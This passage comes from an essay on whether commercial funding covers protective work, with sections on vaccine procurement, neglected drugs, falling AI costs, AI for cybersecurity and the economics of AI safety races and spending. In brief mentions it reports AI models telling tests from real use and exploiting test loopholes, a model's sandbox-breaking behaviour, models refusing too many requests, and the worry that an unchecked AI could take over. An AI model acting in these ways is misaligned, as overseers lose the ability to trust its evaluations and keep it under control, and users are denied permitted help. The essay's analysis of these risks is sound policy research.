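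A guaranteed purchase removes the risk of having no customer, but the company still bears the risk that its vaccine won't work, and it has to pay salaries before it can sell anything. Large companies can cover those costs with income from other products, but they have more profitable things to do. After the failure, the government began putting more money directly into research.

Congress had provided billions of dollars, so lack of money was not the main problem here. But one large appropriation does not protect a country for good, because vaccines expire. CIDRAP's *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management* reports that expired doses of the older anthrax vaccine already in the stockpile could cost $100 million a year. An unused vaccine may still have been worth buying, like fire insurance on a house that never burns, but politicians must keep renewing the purchase while memories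 of the last attack fade.

### Covid-19 and the value of work done for other reasons

An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that cause a person's cells to make a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Scientists target a new virus by changing the instructions while keeping most of the chemistry and manufacturing methods. Research on one disease can therefore be applied to another far more easily than in ordinary drug development.

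Private companies had built much of this technology for other purposes. BioNTech started in Germany in 2008 mainly to treat cancer. Moderna, an American company founded in 2010, worked on vaccines but also hoped to treat cancer, heart disease and rare inherited disorders. Neither had a product on the market when the pandemic began, but investors had already paid for laboratories, skilled staff and a Moderna factory near Boston. BioNTech's partner, Pfizer, added trial sites and production lines that decades of ordinary drug sales had financed.

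Public money had helped to create the same technology. In *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023) searched for American government grants since 1985 that contributed to four essential innovations, including the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells and the structure of the virus's spike protein. The government had spent at least $337 million on directly related work before the pandemic and $31.9 billion in all by March 2022. After the pandemic began, $29.2 billion went to buying vaccines, $2.2 billion to clinical trials and $108 million to manufacturing and science, according to Health Policy Watch's *U.S. Government Invested $31.9 Billion in mRNA Vaccine Research and Procurement*. Another $5.9 billion contributed to mRNA technology indirectly.

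Little of the public money went to preparation. Vaccine purchases cost about 87 times as much as the directly related research before the pandemic. This ratio doesn't show that the research was underfunded, because making and delivering hundreds of millions of doses would have been expensive anyway. But having a vaccine even one month earlier would have been worth a great deal, so more preparation would probably have been a good investment if it had saved any time at all.

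A drug normally takes seven to eight years to get from early human trials to approval. Malan and colleagues found that, of 24 substances for Covid-19 immunisation that received proposed names in 2020–22, eight were on the market by the end of 2022. This speed required both existing commercial laboratories and a large buyer. BioShield had supplied a purchase order, but to a company with far less capacity. Testing was also easier for Covid-19 than for anthrax, because millions of people were catching Covid-19, whereas researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to anthrax to see if a vaccine saves them.

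American taxpayers paid an average of $20.69 a dose for Covid-19 vaccines that cost an estimated $1 to $3 to make, according to CEPR's *Massive Public Investment Made COVID-19 Vaccines Possible*. Some margin was necessary, since investors would not have spent years on mRNA without the hope of profit. But Moderna and Pfizer took in more than $100 billion from the vaccines by March 2023, according to BMJ Group (2023). Because taxpayers had carried part of the risk, governments could have asked for more in return, such as cheaper doses for poor countries. DNDi's *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) describes "vast inequities" in who got the vaccines. The agreement, which WHO members adopted in 2025, requires governments to develop policies on attaching access conditions to public research money.

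Covid-19 was also the kind of protective need that markets handle best. It threatened rich countries, nearly everyone was a potential patient, and governments were desperate to buy. The same mRNA technology would have been available for a virus confined to poor countries, but few companies would have rushed to use it.

### Share, shortfall and displacement in medicine

Companies have sold medicines for well over a century, so biotechnology did not drift from public use into commerce as the internet did. Instead, companies changed which illnesses they studied. For neglected diseases, sponsorship even shifted away from private industry. Industry sponsored 83 percent of the new products that Cohen and colleagues counted for 1975–99 but only 46 percent for 2000–09, when public-private partnerships sponsored another 46 percent.

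The evidence for a shortfall is strongest where scientists had already developed an effective drug. Eflornithine went out of production even though it was safer than an arsenic drug that killed one patient in 20. Antibiotics show a shortfall that isn't caused by poverty, because even wealthy patients don't pay for a drug that is kept in reserve. The VaxGen contract is weaker evidence, since a badly designed purchase can fail however well it is funded.

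Better-paid work has plausibly drawn researchers away from antibiotics. Large drug companies have been leaving the field for years, and a chemist who moves to cancer research stops looking for new antibiotics. Malan and colleagues found that the number of new drug names rose from 968 in 1953–62 to 2,642 in 2013–22, while the number for drugs against infections and parasites fell. But that decline may have occurred because the easiest antibiotics were found first, and the study cannot separate this explanation from the pull of better-paid work.

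Commercial research has also produced some of the best drugs in protective medicine. Eflornithine came from cancer research, as did miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis, while moxidectin was a veterinary drug before it became a treatment for river blindness. In each case a non-profit group or public body helped turn the discovery into a treatment that poor patients could use, but the supply was still not always secure. Goh and colleagues found that a course of miltefosine cost about $48,000 in the United States and $1.33 in Pakistan, and that Asian health programmes often ran short of it.

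## How much protective use does commercial AI development pay for?

The same AI model can draft advertisements for a shop and sort outbreak reports for a health ministry, whereas a drug developed for cancer treats sleeping sickness only by luck. Commercial customers pay to develop the model's ability to read, write code and reason, and people doing protective work can then rent the same abilities without funding their development. If this by-product argument is right, protective uses of AI may need far less dedicated funding than the history of medicine suggests.

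AI companies' revenue and spending are far larger than most protective budgets. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, puts annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, almost ten times what NASA and the USGS spent on all of Landsat 8.

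Cheap enough AI could overcome free-riding. In the earlier example, 1,000 cities each valued a first pathogen station at about $3,000, so no city would pay $1 million for one. Suppose the product is instead an analysis that AI can do entirely by itself, with the same benefits and starting price. If the price falls 13-fold a year, it reaches about $455 after three years. A single city would then buy 64 units for its own use, while the best number for all the cities together is 75. Those 64 units would deliver about 98 percent of the possible benefit, even if the other 999 cities paid nothing.

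### How quickly is AI getting cheaper?

The 13-fold figure is Epoch AI's estimate. Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the researchers took five standard tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each test, they chose a score and found the cheapest way to reach it at different dates over three years. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

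One of the tests, GPQA Diamond, has PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 the cheapest way to score 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. If sorting an outbreak report took as much work as answering one of these questions, a million reports would have cost $300,000 at the first price and $400 at the second.

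Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66 percent a quarter, and the rate slows to 32 percent two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. Protective users who can wait a year or two therefore get most of the saving. They may not need to rent a model if they can run one themselves, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

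Other methods give slower rates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a decline of about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no decline in the last six months. Alternative treatments of the data in Zhu's paper give declines of 29 to 59 percent a year.

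Much of the gap arises because Epoch AI and Zhu measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market and adjusts them for each model's capability. Zhu also measures the price per token (a fragment of text), whereas Epoch AI measures what it costs to answer a whole question. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task too, but could not establish a decline. His data for that test cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest at some level of performance, so they cannot refute Epoch AI's figure.

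The price of the analysis would drop below $3,000, the point at which one city would start buying alone, in a little over two years if it fell 13-fold a year, but in more than 11 years if it fell 40 percent a year. A charity that can switch to the cheapest adequate model every few months will come closer to Epoch AI's rate. A hospital that has spent a year getting one supplier's model approved will see its price fall much more slowly, because the price of any given model drops by only about 7 percent a year, according to Zhu.

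The argument is weaker still when defenders face an attacker. Prices fall for attackers too, so a defender who needs to stay ahead cannot wait for last year's abilities to become cheap. Defenders against a natural virus don't have this problem, because a virus can't use AI.

### What people use AI for, and who pays

OpenAI's largest published study of its users is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues. In a sample of messages from consumer accounts, they found that 73 percent of those sent in June 2025 were unrelated to work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. Nearly 80 percent of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. The study left out business accounts, which pay for a large part of the industry.

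In February 2026, 45 percent of conversations on the website for Anthropic's model, Claude, were for work, 42 percent were personal and 12 percent were for coursework, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Companies can also connect their own software directly to Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic found that this business use leaned toward coding and office work, and that 77 percent of it consisted of handing tasks over to Claude, compared with about half of use on the website.

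In its latest Economic Index, published in June, Anthropic (2026) also sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17 percent, documents and reports 15 percent, and guidance 11 percent. Personal conversations made up about 35 percent of the total on weekdays and nearly 50 percent at weekends.

None of these categories separates protective or civic use from other uses. An epidemiologist's outbreak report and a bank's sales report both count as "work" and "documents". Telling a voter what a ballot measure would do and telling someone how a carburettor works both count as "explanation". In a study of scientists, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of the researchers' Claude sessions, but that category could include work on either vaccines or perfumes.

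Measuring protective use by money or computing power could also mislead. Anthropic found that conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. A short answer about whether two medicines are safe together might prevent a death and add almost no revenue. To measure the protective share, a company would have to classify conversations by who benefits. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably do this with the methods they already use, though the model's classifications would often be guesses.

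### Cybersecurity as a test

Commercial AI development is most likely to pay for protection in cybersecurity. Companies lose money when attackers break in, so they buy defences, even if they also free-ride on one another's. Finding and repairing program flaws also uses the coding skill that AI companies already sell to software firms.

DARPA, the American military research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the code to score the results. By DARPA's account, the systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied repairs for 11 of them.

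The average task cost about $152. That would have bought 36 minutes of an OpenSSL developer's time at the 2014 consulting rate, and a year's donations to OpenSSL at the time, $2,000, would have covered 13 tasks. But the $152 excludes the cost of building the systems, and DARPA awarded nearly $30 million in prizes. Commercial development had supplied the underlying models, and DARPA, a public agency, paid people to turn them into systems that repair shared code.

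In 2026 AI companies began to give defenders some of this help directly. In February OpenAI promised $10 million in credits for cyberdefence. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits equal less than 0.2% of the company's annualised revenue that autumn, and they cost Anthropic less than their list price if it had spare computing power.

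Defenders soon had far more to repair. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws that major organisations disclosed in June 2026, three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Most such flaws exist long before anyone reports them, so the jump more likely reflects a burst of discovery than a sudden decline in software quality. Someone still has to write, test and install each repair, and for shared code that person is often a volunteer.

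Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had suffered a cyber incident. This is mildly encouraging, but a poll can miss a small change, and people often learn of a stolen password months later. The polls also cannot show whether the result reflects good defence or a lack of attacks.

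Finding software flaws cheaply helps less when thousands of people must install the repair. Suppose researchers use AI to find a serious flaw in a programming language that many websites use. The language's maintainers might publish a repair within days, but each site stays exposed until its operator installs it. If news of the flaw leaks before the repair is ready, attackers may benefit first, and a cautious operator may prefer to take the site offline.

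Defenders who rely on commercial models also depend on the supplier's rules. AI companies block some security requests because attackers could make them too, and this can shut out honest researchers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November, blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. That is good for defenders if Anthropic is right, but a private company still decides who may use the most powerful tools, as with Planet's satellite images.

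### Too much private defence and too little sharing

Spending a lot on cybersecurity is not the same as spending it well. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who each decide how much to invest in AI. The attacker's AI strengthens attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective, because attackers study whatever defences they meet and adapt to them. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. The chance of a successful break-in is:

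q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

Here q₀ is the chance when neither side uses AI, and h is how many times stronger AI makes the attack. The defender's investment is d, its effectiveness is δ, and s is how well the defender can collect and use warning signs.

Suppose q₀ is 10 percent and the defender's AI gives δds a value of 4. Against an attacker without AI, the chance of a break-in falls to about 2.2 percent. If the attacker's AI doubles the strength of the attack, the chance rises to 4.3 percent. If it also halves the effectiveness of the defence, the chance is 6.9 percent. The defender is still much better off than if only the attacker had AI, when the chance would be 18 percent.

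Bono then considers a defender with many places to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. The defender's analysts have limited time, so each new place gets less of their attention. What helps is linking the signals, so that a suspicious email prompts a check of the laptop that received it. In the case where attention divides equally, he compares the effect of one more unit of the attacker's AI with that of one more unit of the defender's, starting from a position where neither has invested:

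R = (α / δ₀s) × N / [1 + γ(N − 1)]

N is the number of places, α is how much the attacker's first unit of AI strengthens an attack, and δ₀ is the effectiveness of the defence before attackers adapt. γ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of each place's signals that helps protect the others. A higher R is better for the attacker.

With ten places and no linking, R is ten times as high as with one place. Linking a tenth of the information reduces that to 5.3 times, and linking all of it makes R the same as with one place. Bono proves these results for a single defender and takes the degree of linking as given. He does not model what linking costs, so a firm cannot use the equation to decide how much of it to buy.

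Bono's claims about many firms have weaker support. An attacker who can choose among firms targets the one with the highest expected gain, so when one bank strengthens its defences, the attacker may move to another. Each firm then spends partly to avoid being the most attractive target, and that part of its spending does not protect firms as a group. Bono says that this shifting of attacks leads to overspending, but he does not derive that result in a model with several defenders.

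Bono argues by analogy that firms share too few signals with one another. In the model, linking signals helps a single defender. Sharing between firms has the features of a public good, because some attacks become recognisable only when many firms compare what they have seen, and a firm that contributes its records gets just a small part of the benefit. His conclusion is plausible, but he has not derived it.

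Both claims seem too strong as general rules. Attackers don't always switch to a less protected target. In some versions of Bono's own model, a well-defended target makes AI attacks unprofitable and the attacker gives them up, so private spending reduces total crime. Large security companies also collect signals from thousands of customers and charge for the warnings, so the market supplies some sharing among those who pay. Rival security companies still have reason to keep their records from one another, and a small charity may be unable to afford any of their services.

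The overspending claim is compatible with the earlier model of computer viruses, in which owners bought too little protection, because the two describe different threats. A virus spreads to whoever is exposed, so one owner's protection helps the neighbours. When a thief picks targets, one firm's protection can lead the thief to choose a neighbour instead. Cheaper AI will probably bring more of both kinds of private defence, but it gives firms no new reason to share.

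### What commercial AI does not supply

AI companies can train models more easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer immediately. For example, a computer can test whether code works or compare a mathematics answer with a known solution. All five benchmarks behind the 13-fold estimate are of this kind, so Epoch AI measured the fall in cost where AI was likely to improve fastest. A computer can also check software repairs this way, but nobody can be sure that a plan to contain an epidemic works until an epidemic comes.

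Work that takes judgment is harder for the same models. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own research. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two that rank highest on its index of benchmark scores. Models may get better at such work quickly, since businesses want it too. But a business can learn within months whether an analyst's advice made money, while an adviser on rare disasters may wait decades for comparable feedback.

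Protective work also needs things that commercial demand for AI won't produce. A model might design a vaccine, but someone still has to make and stockpile the doses. It can search satellite images for burned villages only if someone has launched the satellite and kept the images. Many of the most useful records, such as hospital admissions during an outbreak, belong to public bodies that have no budget to clean them up or share them safely. Even a purely digital tool needs someone to build it, so deliberate effort can still affect which applications arrive first.

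A small physical cost is enough to bring free-riding back. Suppose $100,000 of each $1 million in the cities' example pays for pumps, laboratory tests and people to run them, while AI does the rest. Even if the AI became free, a unit would still cost more than 30 times what it is worth to any one city, so no city would buy it alone. Someone, such as a government or foundation, would still have to pay on the cities' behalf, but the bill would be 90 percent lower, which would make it much easier to pay.

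Adopting AI costs money too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which drew on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. A company can cover the cost of a year of disruption with the profits it expects afterwards, but a county health department that reorganises to catch outbreaks sooner gets no such income. Its staff must also keep answering the phones while they learn the new system.

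## Will AI companies spend enough on safety research?

AI safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to detect or contain systems that don't. Others who use AI for protective purposes can often wait until last year's model gets cheap, but safety researchers need to study the newest models, and the companies that build them have the best access. Whether safety research gets enough money therefore depends heavily on what those companies gain from it.

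### Who gains from the research?

A bank that uses AI to answer customers' questions will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, so research on reliability earns money. Research that stops a chatbot from encouraging violence spares its maker a scandal. A company gains less from a safety method that every developer could use, because rivals can copy it for free. It may have the least incentive to prevent rare disasters, since most of the victims would not be its customers.

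Suppose a company is considering four projects, each of which costs $50 million and is worth $200 million to society.

| Invented project | What the company gains | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers for customers | $120 million in extra sales | Yes |
| Preventing a scandal | $60 million in sales it would have lost | Yes |
| A testing method that any developer can use | $20 million, because rivals share the benefit | No |
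| Cutting the risk of a $2 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000 | $10 million, if the company has $100 billion to lose | No |

A company with $1 trillion to lose would gain $100 million from the last project, so it should fund it. Very valuable companies therefore have more reason than small ones to worry about disasters, as long as they expect to lose their own value in one.

The same research can also serve several of these purposes. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. But a company that has to choose between safety projects has reason to prefer the ones that also improve its product.

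Customers cannot reward AI companies for safety improvements they have no way to judge. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before a model is released. Software buyers had similar trouble telling secure products from insecure ones.

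### What do companies spend now?

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of AI companies' research spending that goes to safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He gives no number, and those efforts include informing the public and advocating regulation as well as research.

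Some figures for safety spending are assumptions or recommendations rather than measurements. To run an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that 5 percent of a company's computing power goes to safety research. He also cites a 2024 recommendation by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. According to Gan, one leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That 73 percent includes safety research, along with the far more expensive work of building stronger models.

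Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), so each percentage point of that spending would be about $5.7 billion. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool". Safety research therefore competes directly with customers and the next model for the same chips, which makes displacement more likely here than it was on the internet.

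Anyone who offers a ratio of safety research to other research should state what it counts. Counting safety staff leaves out computing power, and the total depends on whether it includes the engineers who block hackers. Counting published papers leaves out companies' unpublished research and gives a student's short paper the same weight as a two-year project. Gan also warns that outsiders have trouble telling safety research from research that makes models more capable.

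Bengio and colleagues found that 12 AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they intend to manage risks as their models improve. Most such measures are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them. Even a company with a sensible plan may assign too few people to work on it.

### How much would be worth spending?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value that American agencies place on a life when they judge safety rules, about $10 million. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, then avoiding that risk is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than American GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but it is a single sum that people could pay over 10 or 20 years at roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. Jones notes that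 the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP while limiting the spread of Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent.

People should pay that much only if the money removes the whole risk. Jones therefore adds a model of what spending achieves, which comes to:

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^X]

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the most that spending could remove, as a share of that risk. X is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, the disaster would come in ten years if it happens, δ₀ is 1 percent, and φ and ξ are both one-half.

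Jones finds that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, the best amount falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. It falls to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 7.2 percent if a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable part.

He then ran 10 million simulations with different values, drawing the initial risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent and letting the effectiveness of spending range from zero to high. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was best in 65.1 percent of them, and spending nothing was best in 33.1 percent. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, spending at least 1 percent was best in 86.5 percent. All of these simulations include only the benefit of saving people now alive. The percentages depend on the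 range of cases Jones chose to consider, so 65.1 percent is not the probability that the spending is worthwhile.

The main result also conflicts with the simple calculation that Jones starts from. Removing half of a 1 percent risk is worth at most $50,000 to each person, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. A unit of income appears to mean ten years' GDP in the model's calculation of how much risk the spending removes, but one year's GDP in its comparison of the cost with the value of a life.

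If the cost covers all ten years, even the first dollar in the main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. If the other values stay the same, the first dollar breaks even at a risk of about 2.5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected calculation would justify spending several percent of GDP a year. Heavy spending is therefore justified for someone who accepts the researchers' estimates, but not for someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent.

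It also depends on ξ, which nobody has measured. Money helps only if it reaches people who can make progress, and a field that suddenly received 1 percent of American GDP, about $290 billion a year, would struggle to use it well. That sum is almost three times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, so it makes more sense as a guide to what a whole society might spend than as a budget for AI companies.

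### Why rivals make safety harder to afford

A company that fully understood the danger could still spend too little on safety because of its competitors. When one company shortens its safety tests to release a model sooner, the others face pressure to do the same. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), all of them can end up investing less in safety than they would like, without any of them gaining much of an advantage.

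*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. The firms place an enormous value on winning, and a catastrophe hurts all of them whichever firm causes it, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

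In this model, dividing the same resources among more firms raises the share that goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. One explanation is that a firm's safety work matters most if that firm wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals.

When more than a certain number of firms are competing, each keeps racing even though it expects to lose money. For example, five firms might have an equal chance of winning $10 billion, with a 30 percent chance that the winner instead causes a catastrophe that costs every firm $20 billion. Each firm can then expect to lose $4.6 billion. A firm that drops out while the other four continue can expect to lose $6 billion, because it still faces the risk of catastrophe but can no longer win the prize. So all five race, even though they would all be better off if none did.

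Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers might make the race safer, and that firms in a small market may use some of their extra resources for safety. But fewer competitors can also charge customers more, as the internet's backbone carriers did. The model also gives no way to measure how many firms would be too many in practice.

There is some evidence that people behave as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development that offered a larger immediate reward. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment may understate the temptation for AI companies, because players bore the extra risk themselves, whereas harm caused by an AI company would also fall on everyone else.

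### Would more safety spending slow the race?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a numerical model of a race between three companies. The race starts with an AI that can automate the engineering behind AI research and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Gan's scenario | Computing power used to improve models | Chance of catastrophe |
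|---|---|---|
| All race, with 5% on safety | 50% | 75% |
| One company slows almost to a halt | 35% at each of its rivals | 57% |
| All race, with 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| All follow a common speed rule, with 5% on safety | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Gan took the 75 percent risk in the first row from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he starts from 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. In both cases the rule is the one that suits the companies best, and it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

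The third row shows that multiplying safety's share by five cuts the risk by less than a third, because the companies respond to the lower danger by racing faster. If they followed a common speed rule and put 25 percent into safety, the risk would be 4.1 percent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two firms that each choose how fast to develop. They may still race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as they can develop.

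These models assume that the companies' rewards come from winning. Gan leaves out the revenue that companies earn from customers before anyone wins, so the companies in his model cannot lose sales by selling an unsafe product. This probably makes them race harder than real companies would.

It also matters whether rivals can see what each other is doing. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause that every competitor joined. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, use this exchange to introduce a model of two firms that each want to stop, but only if the other does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they race only to a limited extent. If each finds out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster strikes. Faster detection usually helps, although it can also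 tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

### The plan to use AI for safety research

Companies may not need to hire thousands of safety researchers if AI can do the work. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety plans that they will rely more on AI for safety as AI improves. If AI helps companies build stronger models faster, it could also speed up safety research.

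Cotra argues that people who check everything the AI does will slow the research down, but if they stop checking, they may give a badly behaved AI the power to take over. The companies therefore need good methods for controlling and inspecting AI before they can safely rely on it to invent better methods.

She also doubts that enough of the AI labour would go to protective work. AI becomes most useful for safety at the same time as it becomes most useful for building the next model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Zvi Mowshowitz says that using AI to build better AI is the company's core business strategy. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Moving half of its AI researchers to safety would therefore hurt its competitive position most just when the safety plan calls for the move.

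Waiting has another drawback. In Gan's model of how a company divides its computing power, safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so a company should do more safety research early, relative to what it gives customers. In the model, shifting computing power this way takes away about 11.5 percent of the service customers would have received and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous scenario. Starting early might be the wrong choice if better AI made safety research productive fast enough. The companies' plan depends on that happening, but they could do more safety research now and still expand it later.

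In July 2023, OpenAI tried to commit itself in advance by pledging 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to making sure that AI much smarter than people would remain under control. The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it didn't cover computing power acquired later. If a company has 100 chips, sets 20 aside and then doubles its total every year, those 20 chips make up only 1.25 percent of the total after four years.

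Even so, the team meant to use the computing power lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI continued safety research elsewhere in the company. But researchers who rely on a voluntary pledge have little protection when a more profitable project could use the same chips.

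### Can customers and reputation make up the difference?

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe because safety helps them succeed. This hope has some basis. A business that trusts an AI with its accounts has a strong reason to avoid a supplier whose models misbehave, and employees who care about safety may refuse to work for a careless company.

In September 2026, OpenAI at first limited the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, while Anthropic updated its models after customers complained about cost, data sharing and a model that refused too many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to reassure governments without putting off investors. Fixing needless refusals is an improvement, but customers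 who run into a safeguard every day will press harder to change it than the people it protects from disasters will press to keep it.

Amodei no longer thinks competition on safety is enough. In the same essay, he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that protection can keep up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous and writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money." But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

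Anthropic's filing partly supports that doubt. Mowshowitz reads it as playing down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. By his account, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will not slow down alone, even though it is a public benefit corporation. That refusal is understandable in Gan's race, where a company that almost halts its own progress gives up the lead and achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

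### The White House accord and the antitrust obstacle

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company promises internal controls on dangerous abilities, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

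An auditor could catch a company that neglects its own rules, which would make safety more visible to investors and customers. But the accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It does not require companies to publish the audits, and it lets them decide how much computing power to use for building stronger models. Gan expects that the accord could reduce the danger somewhat but would not slow the race.

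The companies could promise each other more, but antitrust law makes that risky. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking the law, because customers lose the benefits of competition. American officials instead judge certain research ventures and shared standards by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. A common method for testing models probably fits that category better than a joint promise to release them more slowly. Gan reports that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

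AI companies have asked for an exemption that would let them meet to discuss the speed of development. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". That suspicion is reasonable, since companies could also use the meetings to keep prices high. But they may have a less cynical motive. In the race model, each company would like to be more careful but would fall behind if it did so alone, so they want common rules. The exemption could help them both agree on those rules and keep prices high.

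A law that binds every company avoids the problem, because companies can obey it without making an agreement with their competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, proposes principles for such a law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, which cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI improves itself, and slower progress in general. None of them sets a minimum budget for safety research.

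The AI Futures Project has proposed requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research. Inspectors can count chips, but a company could meet its quota with reliability research it would have paid for anyway. To change what companies study, the law would have to specify work on rare disasters and on methods that every developer can use. Alternatively, a government could tax AI chips, an option Jones raises, and let people outside the companies choose which research to fund.

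## Who will pay for AI that helps people judge what is true and reach agreement?

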